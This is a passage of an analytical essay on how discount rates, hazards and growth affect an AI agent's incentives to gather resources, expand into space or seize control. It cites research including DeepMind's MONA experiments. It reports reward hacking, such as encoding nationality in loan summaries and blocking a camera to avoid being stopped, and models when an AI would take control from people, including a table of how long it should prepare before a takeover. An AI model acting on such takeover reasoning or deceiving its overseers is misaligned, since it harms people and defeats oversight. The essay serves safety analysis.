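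An agent can also grow more patient without being inconsistent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which applies Lattimore and Hutter's framework to a simulated agent, describes a time-consistent discount function under which the agent's effective horizon grows, so it plans further ahead as it ages. For example, suppose an agent gives year t of its life a weight of 1/t² and never changes these weights. When it is ten years old, about half of the remaining weight falls within the next ten years. When it is a thousand years old, about half falls within the next thousand.

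### An agent that never gets around to its goal

An agent that doesn't discount the future has the opposite problem. Suppose it wants paperclips and owns machines that build more machines, so its stock grows by 5% a year without limit. It can convert everything into paperclips at any time, but that ends the growth. Converting next year always gives 5% more paperclips than converting this year, so no year is best. If the agent compares only those two options each year, it always waits and never makes a paperclip.

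Lattimore and Hutter rule out such cases by assuming that the value left in the distant future shrinks to nothing. Without this assumption, they note, an agent may not have even a nearly optimal plan. In their example, the rewards for stopping are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that doesn't discount the future has no best time to stop, but stopping at step 99 gets it within 1% of the upper limit. If the reward instead grows by 5% forever, it has no upper limit, so every plan falls infinitely far short of what is possible.

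Discounting doesn't always solve the problem. If the stock grows by 5% a year and ρ + h is 3%, waiting increases the expected value of the paperclips by about 2% a year, forever. The agent stops waiting only when growth falls below ρ + h.

Growth would fall eventually, because the machines would run out of material. Suppose the stock starts at 1% of the maximum, and its growth rate is 10% a year when it is very small and declines steadily to zero at the maximum. The agent should convert everything when the growth rate has dropped to ρ + h:

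| ρ + h per year | When the agent makes its paperclips | Stock by then, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | After 46 years | 50% |
| 1% | After 68 years | 90% |
| 0.1% | After 92 years | 99% |
| 0 | Never | Approaches 100% |

A hazard of one in a thousand is enough to make the agent act within a century. No agent could reduce its hazard to exactly zero, so endless postponement is mostly a defect of the mathematical model. But a patient agent that has secured its resources may still leave them unused for a very long time while they grow.

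This would do little to help anyone who needed the resources, because the agent still has strong reason to collect machines and defend them until it makes its first paperclip.

### Would steep discounting make an AI safer?

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) review the proposal to give an artificial general intelligence (an AI at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains) a high discount rate. This would limit the AI's long-term planning and make it more predictable. They class this as a "motivational weakness" because it might make the AI easier to control from outside but would not improve its values.

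People could bargain with an impatient AI by giving it resources promptly. If an AI discounts at 50% a year and a takeover would take five years, success is worth only 8% as much to it as immediate success. But 8% of everything is still a lot to an AI whose utility is linear in resources. If such an AI could certainly take everything within a year, it would have to discount by about 5.5% a *day* to accept a billionth of all resources now instead. If the takeover needed only a week, the figure would be about 95% a day, which would make the AI nearly useless for any job lasting two weeks.

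The design therefore works only against plans that take a long time to benefit the AI. A steeply discounting AI would probably not spend decades quietly gathering influence, but it might still empty a bank account today. It might also do damage that unfolds slowly. At ρ = 10%, it would accept a loss of 100 units in 50 years for one unit of benefit today, because the loss has a present weight of only 0.67. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise this concern about humanity's long-term future, and point out that people arguably already behave this way when they use up finite natural resources.

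Another objection is that an AI can reach long-term goals through a series of short-term ones. Suppose an AI gains a little more computing time each day by taking over another server. Each takeover benefits the AI the same day, so after a year it may control a large part of a network without ever having planned to. Discounting stops it only where a step requires a short-term sacrifice, such as a month of work on a power station that produces nothing until it is finished.

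Competition creates a further problem, because patient agents tend to end up with most of the resources. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth that earns 5% a year, and each year they consume a share of it equal to their discount rate, as agents with logarithmic utility would. If one agent's rate is 1% and the other's is 4%, the patient agent owns about 95% of their combined wealth after a century. People would therefore gradually come to own more than an AI that was less patient than they were. But this wouldn't protect them from a patient AI, and an impatient AI would be a poor long-run ally against one.

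Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that motivational weaknesses may be useful and are worth studying, but that nobody should rely on them alone, particularly with a superintelligence. They add that an arms race could give developers a considerable incentive to loosen or remove these weaknesses. That seems right for discounting, since long-term planning is much of what customers would want from an advanced AI.

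### Training with a short horizon

Developers can also shorten the horizon over which training rewards an AI, and leave the long-term thinking to people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward by behaving in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because people may not notice what the early steps are for.

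Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise the sum of its present and later rewards, so an action can be reinforced for what it makes possible later. MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. To keep the AI useful, an overseer judges how much each action would help in the future and adds that estimate to the immediate reward. The AI can therefore learn to take steps toward a distant goal, but only steps whose usefulness the overseer can recognise.

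Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, when choosing an action, has an incentive to control the current reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. A resource grab whose benefits came ten steps later would therefore bring no extra reward in training unless the overseer approved of the grab itself. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, perhaps by presenting the grab as a sensible purchase.

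Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

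In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only that summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

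The remaining environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent learned to block the camera when this horizon was long. A short horizon prevented that, but the agent then failed to get the box into the hole if the overseer's approval was unreliable. Even with very unreliable approval, the agent did the job without blocking the camera at some horizon in between.

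The agent blocks the camera to avoid being stopped, because it can then collect more reward. This is a small example of the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Shortening the horizon removed this incentive. But the experiments had only two steps or took place on a small grid, so they provide little evidence about an AI that can plan much further ahead.

The overseer also has to base its approval on a prediction of how an action will turn out, not on the observed outcome. When the researchers let another copy of the loan model finish the task and used its result as the approval, the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary. Similarly, rewarding an AI for how well its acquisitions had turned out would bring back the incentive to acquire things.

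MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. For example, a model could still write code that checks for the expected tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small for an unacceptably dangerous action. They admit that this could severely limit a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. A horizon of several steps allows more useful work but makes multi-step hacking more likely. It is also a moving horizon, like the one that made Lattimore and Hutter's agent wait forever, and Farquhar and colleagues say its effects are hard to predict.

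MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned that move, since no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the AI systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could mostly catch in other ways. A developer competing to build one of these more advanced systems would give up performance just when it was most valuable.

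Training an AI with a short horizon also does not guarantee that its goals will be short-term. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide. A model that got a character or goals from another part of its training may still pursue a long plan. An overseer who keeps approving steps toward a distant goal might also teach an AI to care about the goal itself.

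The γ in a training formula is therefore not the same thing as the ρ in an agent's preferences, and developers would have to learn ρ by observing the agent's choices. One round of tests might not be enough, because the agent that weights year t by 1/t² would look short-sighted to anyone who tested it in its first few years.

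## How does the speed of expansion change what is worth seizing?

The paperclip maker whose stock of machines grew by up to 10% a year stopped growing because it ran out of material. Space contains far more material, but nothing travels faster than light, so the paperclip maker would have to wait for most of it. How much of the universe is worth taking therefore depends heavily on how patient the agent is.

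The agent could send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. If they spread in every direction at a constant speed, after t years they will have reached a sphere with a radius proportional to t and a volume proportional to t³. They gain new territory only at the surface, so the volume they add each year is proportional to t². The total volume therefore grows by a fraction 3/t per year, which is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a millennium and 0.0003% after a million years.

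Discounting shrinks value by the same proportion every year, so it eventually wins. If every cubic light-year is equally valuable, the territory reached at time t has a present value proportional to

t²e^(−ρt).

The slope of this curve is t(2 − ρt)e^(−ρt), which is positive before t = 2/ρ and negative afterward. The most valuable year of the whole expansion is therefore year 2/ρ:

| Pure discount rate ρ | Most valuable year | Half of all present value reached by | 90% reached by |
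|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | Year 267 | Year 532 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | Year 2,670 | Year 5,320 |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | Year 26,700 | Year 53,200 |

An agent with ρ = 1% that expands at half the speed of light gets 90% of the value of an infinite universe from within 266 light-years of home, a small distance compared with the Milky Way's diameter of about 100,000 light-years.

Because matter is not spread evenly, Bostrom expects growth to come in spurts as probes reach nearby planets and solar systems. The Milky Way is roughly a disc, so while the probes are filling it, the territory they add each year grows only in proportion to t. Growth becomes uneven again as they reach nearby galaxies, then returns to t² at scales where galaxies are spread fairly evenly. After a similar cycle with superclusters of galaxies, growth falls to zero because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries everything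 else out of reach.

The thickness of the galaxy's disc changes some of the figures in the table. If the disc is 1,000 light-years thick and the probes travel at half the speed of light, they reach its upper and lower edges after about 1,000 years. The value of new territory then follows te^(−ρt), which peaks at 1/ρ. For an agent with ρ = 0.1%, the best year moves from 2,000 to about 1,000. For an agent with ρ = 1%, the best year doesn't change, because it comes long before the probes reach the edges.

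### Does discounting ever end the expansion?

Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent need not stop expanding once new territory has almost no present value. A probe launched 100 million years from now would bring resources worth almost nothing today, but the resources used to launch it would also be worth almost nothing today, because the agent discounts both. He adds that this holds "modulo a constant factor", and that factor turns out to be important.

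Let a launch cost C, and let the probe travel for d years and then gain resources worth Y. Today, a launch planned for time t is worth

e^(−ρt) × (Ye^(−ρd) − C).

Bostrom is right about t. Postponing the launch shrinks the whole expression without changing its sign, so if a launch is worthwhile today, the same launch is worthwhile in 100 million years. But the agent pays for the probe d years before it gains anything, and the factor e^(−ρd) remains however late the launch is. The probe is worth sending only if

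ρ < ln(Y/C)/d.

If the resources are worth a million times the launch and the probe travels at half the speed of light, the limits are:

| Destination | Travel time | Worthwhile if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 1.6 a year |
| A star 100 light-years away | 200 years | 7% a year |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 150,000 years | 9 in 100,000 a year |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 3 in a million a year |

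At a discount rate of 1.6 a year, a reward one year away is worth a fifth as much as the same reward now. Almost any agent that plans ahead would therefore go to the nearest star, but only an extremely patient one would go to Andromeda.

An agent with ρ = 1% accepts journeys of up to about 1,380 years, in which a probe travels 690 light-years. It would still settle the whole Milky Way, because each settled star can launch probes to its neighbours, and each of these short trips passes the test on its own. It would then stop, because the trip to Andromeda is justified only if Y is more than 10^21,000 times C, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Travelling at nearly the speed of light would halve the exponent, but the required ratio would still be far too large. The agent could reach Andromeda only by stopping at stray stars or other material at least every 690 light-years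 along the way.

These limits depend on what counts as part of the yield. So far Y has included only what the probe gains at its destination. If the agent also counts every star that the probe's descendants will settle later, Y is larger. With as many stars per cubic light-year as there are near the Sun, and no delay at each stop, an agent with ρ = 1% would value all this later settlement at about 12,600 times the first star. That raises its longest acceptable journey from 1,380 years to about 2,330. Rapid growth after arrival has a similar effect. Forty quick doublings would multiply Y by a trillion, but this adds only 28 to the logarithm, and the trip to Andromeda needs 50,000. (Growth above ρ forever would make Y infinite, but the material would run out first.)

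The test also assumes that the agent values resources wherever they are. Bostrom expects even an agent that cares only about its home planet to harvest the cosmos, since a single probe that takes few resources to build could start the process, but that agent has to wait for the harvest to reach home. With ρ = 1% and a return trip at the same speed, only material within about 345 light-years is worth fetching. Short hops don't extend this limit, because the material still has to travel the whole distance home. If the probes build computers and send back only the results by radio, the limit rises to about 460 light-years. Bostrom's conclusion holds for a perfectly patient agent, but an even slightly impatient one would leave most of the cosmos alone.

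Impatience makes a long journey less worthwhile, but danger at home does not if the probe can pursue the goal by itself. A perfectly patient agent that faces a 1% yearly risk of destruction on Earth has good reason to send a probe to Andromeda, because the probe may be all that survives.

### What would a launch to other galaxies take?

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They were interested in why we see no aliens, but their design would work equally well for a superintelligence.

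The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it from Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on the planet powers the first mines and launchers, which throw material into space. Machines take five years to turn this material into collectors and put them in the right orbits, and the collectors beam energy back to speed up the mining. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of that energy goes to lifting material off the planet, and that half the planet's material is suitable for collectors. Dismantling Mercury then takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

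Even a very impatient agent would find this worthwhile. The finished swarm covers about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the first panels. If the agent gives up the power of those panels and gains the power of the swarm, the earlier test gives a limit for ρ of about 1.2 a year. Only an agent that values next year at less than 30% of this year would turn down the project.

The timetable is still optimistic. The collecting area has to double about 55 times in 31 years, and the model includes energy and material but not how quickly the mines, factories and launchers could multiply. If they doubled once a year, the swarm would take about 55 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core while taking the planet apart. But they are right that the details matter fairly little when growth is exponential, because even a much slower cycle would finish in a few centuries.

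Each probe in their main design carries a replicator, the part that copies itself, weighing 30 grams. Guns or lasers powered by the swarm accelerate the probe, so it needs a rocket only to slow down when it arrives:

| Rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
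| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Faster probes reach more galaxies because the universe's expansion has less time to carry them away. The launch times assume that all of the swarm's power goes to the launches. With a 500-tonne replicator, the weight of a conservative design from 1980, the launch times for these three rockets increase to between 938 and 11,400 years.

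Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights to hops from star to star, since a longer trip through empty space needs little more than a longer wait. For a discounting agent, that wait is the main drawback. By their figures, a swarm around another Sun-like star would collect in one year about 2 × 10¹² times the energy needed to launch a pair of fission probes. Yet using this ratio instead of a million only raises the limit on ρ for Andromeda from about 3 to 6 in a million a year. For a journey of a billion years, ρ must be below about 3 in 100 million a year.

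The choice between hops and direct flights also affects whether distant copies keep the agent's goal. Suppose each round of copying has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal. Crossing 75,000 light-years in hops of ten light-years takes 7,500 rounds, after which the chance that the goal is still intact is about 0.06%. With hops of 690 light-years, the chance is 90%. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme reaches nearly every star in two or three generations, so the goal has little chance to drift. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts an early warning from Carl Sagan and William Newman that unconstrained self-replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and that advanced civilizations might avoid building them.

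Speed matters more than an early start for distant targets. A probe travelling at 80% of light speed reaches Andromeda 1.9 million years sooner than one travelling at 50%, so an agent could spend a million years developing the faster probe and still arrive first. For the nearest star, the faster probe saves only about three years. An agent that expects better engines soon might therefore launch slow probes at nearby stars and wait before aiming at other galaxies. (It might launch early anyway if it feared that another civilization would get there first.)

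### Dust and collisions

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that 31 probes should be enough for one to reach the most distant targets, and round this up to 40. But the number rises exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the same formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes per galaxy for the longest trips. They concede that this much dust would make it hard to travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda.

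Rocket mass is similarly sensitive to speed. A fission rocket would have to weigh 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop one travelling at 80% of it. Magnetic sails that brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field might avoid the problem, but nobody has built anything close to such a rocket or sail.

More recent work casts doubt on whether a Dyson swarm would last. *Eternity in six hours* treats collisions between collectors as a problem that careful coordination can solve. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates how long a swarm lasts if that coordination fails. If the orbits are random, a typical collector can be hit in as little as one orbital period divided by the fraction of starlight the swarm blocks. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, that is 88 days for a complete swarm and about 2.4 years for one that blocks a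 tenth of the light. Each collision creates fragments that destroy more collectors. Arranging collectors in orderly belts delays this, but disturbances such as starspots gradually disorder the belts. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that an unguided, randomized Dyson swarm would destroy itself immediately.

This is not a serious obstacle to a launch that takes six hours, provided that guidance works during the decades of construction. It matters much more to an agent that wants to keep the Sun's energy. A fault in the system that steers the swarm could destroy all of its vast number of parts, so this is another case of many copies with a common cause of failure. The agent would have to use part of the swarm's output to maintain it for as long as it wanted the rest.

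Probes can also spread quickly without controlling much territory. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a probe needs only a tiny part of a solar system's material to copy itself, so it would copy itself and move on instead of filling the system first. This makes sense for exploration, but an agent that wants energy or computers has to leave machines behind to collect the energy or build the computers, and it may be able to use only a small part of the territory its probes have visited.

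How this affects people depends mostly on the first few decades. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block Earth's sunlight. Leaving a gap that kept the whole Sun visible from Earth would reduce the swarm's output by about one part in 70,000, which would delay a six-hour launch by about a third of a second. An agent that cared even slightly about people would probably accept that delay, but a completely indifferent one would have no reason to.

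### The exponential phase on Earth

Before space travel times limit an agent's growth, that growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this phase an industrial explosion. Once AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour, factories can produce more factories without waiting for workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even months, based on how long factories and robots take to build today. More speculatively, they suggest it could double in days or weeks at peak growth, since fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week.

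In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more detailed estimate. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the robots and computer chips needed to replace workers, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. Output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. If half the output goes to consumption, output doubles every 20 months. He assumes no technological progress beyond full automation, so a superintelligence could presumably expand faster.

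These rates apply to an economy already reorganised around growth. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double from today's level, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and output can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of one type of precision gear currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the present number.

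Computer chips may be a worse bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* doubts that production of the most advanced chips could double every year with current technology. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the necessary capital and that extra spending can compensate for long lead times, but he admits he hasn't examined the question in detail. The doubt seems reasonable, because an input that makes up a small share of total cost can still hold up everything else if it has no substitute.

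Shortages of raw materials would probably slow growth only a little at first. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large by present methods would use up most of the reserves, so the economy would have to switch to electricity and grow more slowly. Energy also limits how fast the economy can grow. A power station has to produce enough energy to build the next one, and *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* argues that the time this takes can't fall below a minimum set by the mass of material and the energy needed to make each kilogram of it.

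The phase of exponential growth is short if growth is fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now, an increase of about seven doublings. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output in space, and using it at 10% efficiency, would supply more than a billion times as much as people use now, or about 30 doublings. An agent that doubled its industry every year would reach that level in three decades, and within a few more decades the speed of light would limit it to slower growth.

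Until then, an agent that delays its expansion loses a lot of production. Binder notes that when output doubles yearly, an agent with a two-year head start produces four times as much. Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 69%, so even an impatient agent that discounted the future at 50% a year would do better by building more factories than by using them for its goal.

Rapid growth weakens the case for very durable infrastructure, though. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, makes the point that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. If an agent's industry doubles every year, it can invest about a thousandth of a power station's price today and have enough to replace the station in ten years. It should therefore pay only 0.1% more for a station that lasts 20 years than for one that lasts 10. At a growth rate of 1% a year,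 it should pay 90% more. Protection against pandemics or nuclear explosions would still be worthwhile, because losing everything at once would end the growth. So an agent in this phase would have reason to protect its ability to rebuild, and to let most individual buildings wear out.

The value of seizing what people have already built also falls quickly as an AI's own industry grows. Suppose that industry doubles every year while human industry stays the same size. If human industry is ten times as large, taking all of it intact gives the AI 3.5 years' worth of growth. If the two are equal, it gains one year. Once the AI's industry is 100 times as large, it gains five days. Human factories are therefore most valuable to an AI when it is still weak and least able to take them. By the time it could seize them easily, it might want the land and minerals underneath more than the factories, and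 might not even consider the factories worth fighting for.

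## Would an agent that does not discount the future need to hurry?

An agent with a pure discount rate of zero doesn't mind waiting, but it can still lose something by waiting. Suppose it has a plan to take control of some resources, and the plan is worth V if it starts today. If it starts a year later, the plan is worth roughly

V × (1 − ρ − h − k − x).

The pure discount rate ρ and the hazard rate h are the same as before. Rivals take a share k of the resources during the year, and the expansion of the universe carries a share x out of reach. For a perfectly patient agent, ρ is zero, which leaves h, k and x.

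A danger makes delay riskier only if acting sooner would shorten the agent's exposure to it. If a comet will either hit or miss in ten years whatever the agent does, starting the plan a year earlier doesn't improve the agent's chance of surviving. A permanent danger that nothing can reduce would also make the agent hurry, because it would have few years in which to use anything. But such an agent would never get far into space. If the danger had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be less than one in 10⁴³.

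### What the expanding universe takes away

Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe a civilization could ever reach. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The sphere within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year (ignoring the stretching of space itself). Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so each year the sphere loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume, or roughly one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies.

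Slower probes lose almost the same fraction. A probe that keeps up half the speed of light can reach half as far, and its range shrinks half as fast. By Ord's figures, which hold for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, a late starter could still reach this share of the galaxies that are within range today:

| Years of waiting | Share still within range |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.98% |
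| 10 million | 99.8% |
| 100 million | 98% |
| 1 billion | 80% |
| 10 billion | 20% |

After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group remains within reach, because gravity holds its 55 galaxies together. An agent content with those galaxies loses nothing to cosmic expansion.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the yearly figure to argue against a "grand strategy of haste" for humanity. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what the settlers achieve by one part in 5 billion. An even smaller gain in speed is enough, because a probe that is 1% faster can reach about 3% more volume. An agent could delay launch by nearly 150 million years to gain that 1% and still reach more volume than if it had left at once.

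These figures assume that the energy driving the expansion stays constant over time, as in the standard model of cosmology. Ord notes that measurements agree with that model to within about 10%, but that the limits could be very different if the model is wrong.

### A little safety is worth a long delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for settling space as fast as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that speed matters most.

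Bostrom concludes instead that safety matters more than speed, because a catastrophe could lose all of these lives, whereas a delay loses only a small fraction of them. The fraction is small because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people could realistically affect last for years or decades. He estimates that cutting the risk of total failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

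This estimate is cautious by Ord's figures. At one part in 5 billion a year, it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies. Stars also burn while the agent waits, and a star like the Sun, with about 5 billion years left, loses about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light each year. Counting both losses, an agent that waits about 25 million years loses 1%. An agent with better technology might lose much less from the burning, since Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7%.

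A percentage point is worth even more to an agent that is likely to fail. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% increases an agent's expected resources by about 1%, but raising it from 10% to 11% increases them by 10%. By Ord's figures, a 10% gain would justify a delay of about half a billion years.

Bostrom's argument is about human lives, but it applies equally to an agent that wants to make paperclips. It requires a goal whose value adds up across resources and does not depend on when the agent uses them. If utility grows more slowly than resources, safety matters even more. An agent with square-root utility loses only 0.5% of its utility when it loses 1% of the galaxies, so it would wait about twice as long for the same reduction in risk.

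Even a little impatience greatly shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, a 1% gain in safety justifies one year of delay instead of millions. At 0.0001% a year, it justifies 10,000 years.

A goal can also be urgent without any discounting. Bostrom argues that people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway have a reason to want advanced technology soon, because existing people may die before it can help them. An AI that wanted to save today's species or cure today's patients would have the same kind of reason to hurry.

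### Does taking resources make the agent safer?

A perfectly patient agent with no rivals has almost no reason to hurry unless taking resources lowers its total risk. Spreading out is the most plausible way to lower that risk. Ord compares a civilization spread over many stars to a species, which is far harder to destroy than any one of its members.

Suppose an agent exists only on Earth, where each year there is a 0.1% chance that a disaster destroys it. A settlement around another star would survive any such disaster and could keep pursuing the agent's goal. Each year without the settlement costs the agent an expected 0.1% of its future, as much as it would lose to 5 million years of cosmic expansion, so it should hurry to establish one even if it does not discount the future.

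But it should hurry to found *one* settlement. As with the backup sites discussed earlier, a second site removes nearly all of the risk that the sites don't share, and a third adds very little. The agent needs only a probe and a launcher to found it. The wish to spread out is therefore a good reason to take a few resources early, but a much weaker reason to take all of them.

The settlements also have to be safe from one another. Ord expects that a war or a harmful ideology could spread between distant settlements while they can still communicate. Cosmic expansion will take about 150 billion years to isolate the groups of galaxies, after which a disaster in one can no longer reach the others.

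Taking resources that people are using can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of provoking resistance that destroys it if it seizes control today, and could reduce this to 1% by preparing for longer. Success would make it permanently safe. How long it should be willing to prepare depends on how much danger it is in meanwhile:

| Hazard per year while it waits | Longest preparation worth making |
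|---|---|
| 10% | 11 months |
| 1% | 9.5 years |
| 0.1% | 95 years |
| 1 in a million | 95,000 years |
| None, apart from cosmic expansion | About 500 million years |

This is the earlier stopping rule applied to an agent with no impatience. Such an agent prepares for less time if people threaten it than if they leave it alone. In every row, it still seizes control eventually, when people have much less chance of stopping it. It would hold back permanently only if it valued something that a seizure would destroy, or if it could become just as safe without one.

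### Rivals on Earth and in space

An agent with a rival on Earth could lose a lot by waiting. If there is a 20% chance each year that another superintelligence takes everything, the expected loss from waiting a year is a billion times the loss from the universe's expansion. Even then, the agent gains by acting early only if this improves its chances against the rival, and attacking a stronger rival prematurely would make it lose sooner.

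Bostrom grants that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to invest in more resources, and that an agent that starts late may find everything within reach already taken. He adds that uncertainty about other superintelligences creates strategic complications that nobody fully understands. For example, an agent might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. If it sees a 1% chance that it is being tested and will be destroyed for seizing power, and it could find out by waiting, then finding out is worth delaying cosmic expansion by about 50 million years.

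Rivals could also come from other planets. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far away they are. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and stop only when they meet one another.

Their argument starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. An advanced civilization probably needs several unlikely steps in sequence, such as the origin of life and then of complex life. The chance of completing n such steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long, so we should expect most civilizations to appear much later than ours.

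Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it still empty must have appeared early. They also infer that these civilizations expand very fast, because otherwise we would probably see the regions they control. They estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

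A rough calculation shows what this means for an agent on Earth. Suppose rivals are approaching from every direction at the agent's own speed, and the two sides will meet in T years if the agent sets out today. If it sets out a year late, the border ends up half a year's travel closer to Earth. The agent's territory has a radius of T years' travel, so it loses about 3/(2T) of its volume. This is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion for each year of delay, or roughly 4 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion. It is still tiny:

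| Source of loss | Assumed loss per year | Delay that costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A rival on Earth | 20% | 16 days |
| Pure impatience | 1% | 1 year |
| A danger that action would end | 0.1% | 10 years |
| Aliens who will arrive in a billion years | 1.5 in a billion | 7 million years |
| Cosmic expansion | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

So even if Hanson and colleagues are right, aliens give an agent no reason to rush this century. Their estimate of how many civilizations there are could be wrong, because humans would not be unusually early if planets around small, long-lived stars were almost never habitable. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's.

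Rivals could also be closer than the model suggests. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that if machines expand without visibly changing their surroundings, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is coming. Ord describes how a civilization could stay hidden by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer reach anyone outside its future territory. Even a civilization that didn't hide might give little warning, because if it expanded at half the speed of light, it would already be halfway here when astronomers first saw it.

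The possibility that rivals are close adds little to the value of an early start. Suppose the agent thinks rivals are equally likely to arrive in a million years or in a billion. In the billion-year case, it can win a billion times as much territory as in the million-year case, and each year of delay loses it a million times as much. Nearly all of its expected loss from delay therefore comes from the case where rivals are far away. If they are close, the agent's main concern is whether they will attack, so it needs defences more than distant stars.

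### Racing to the frontier

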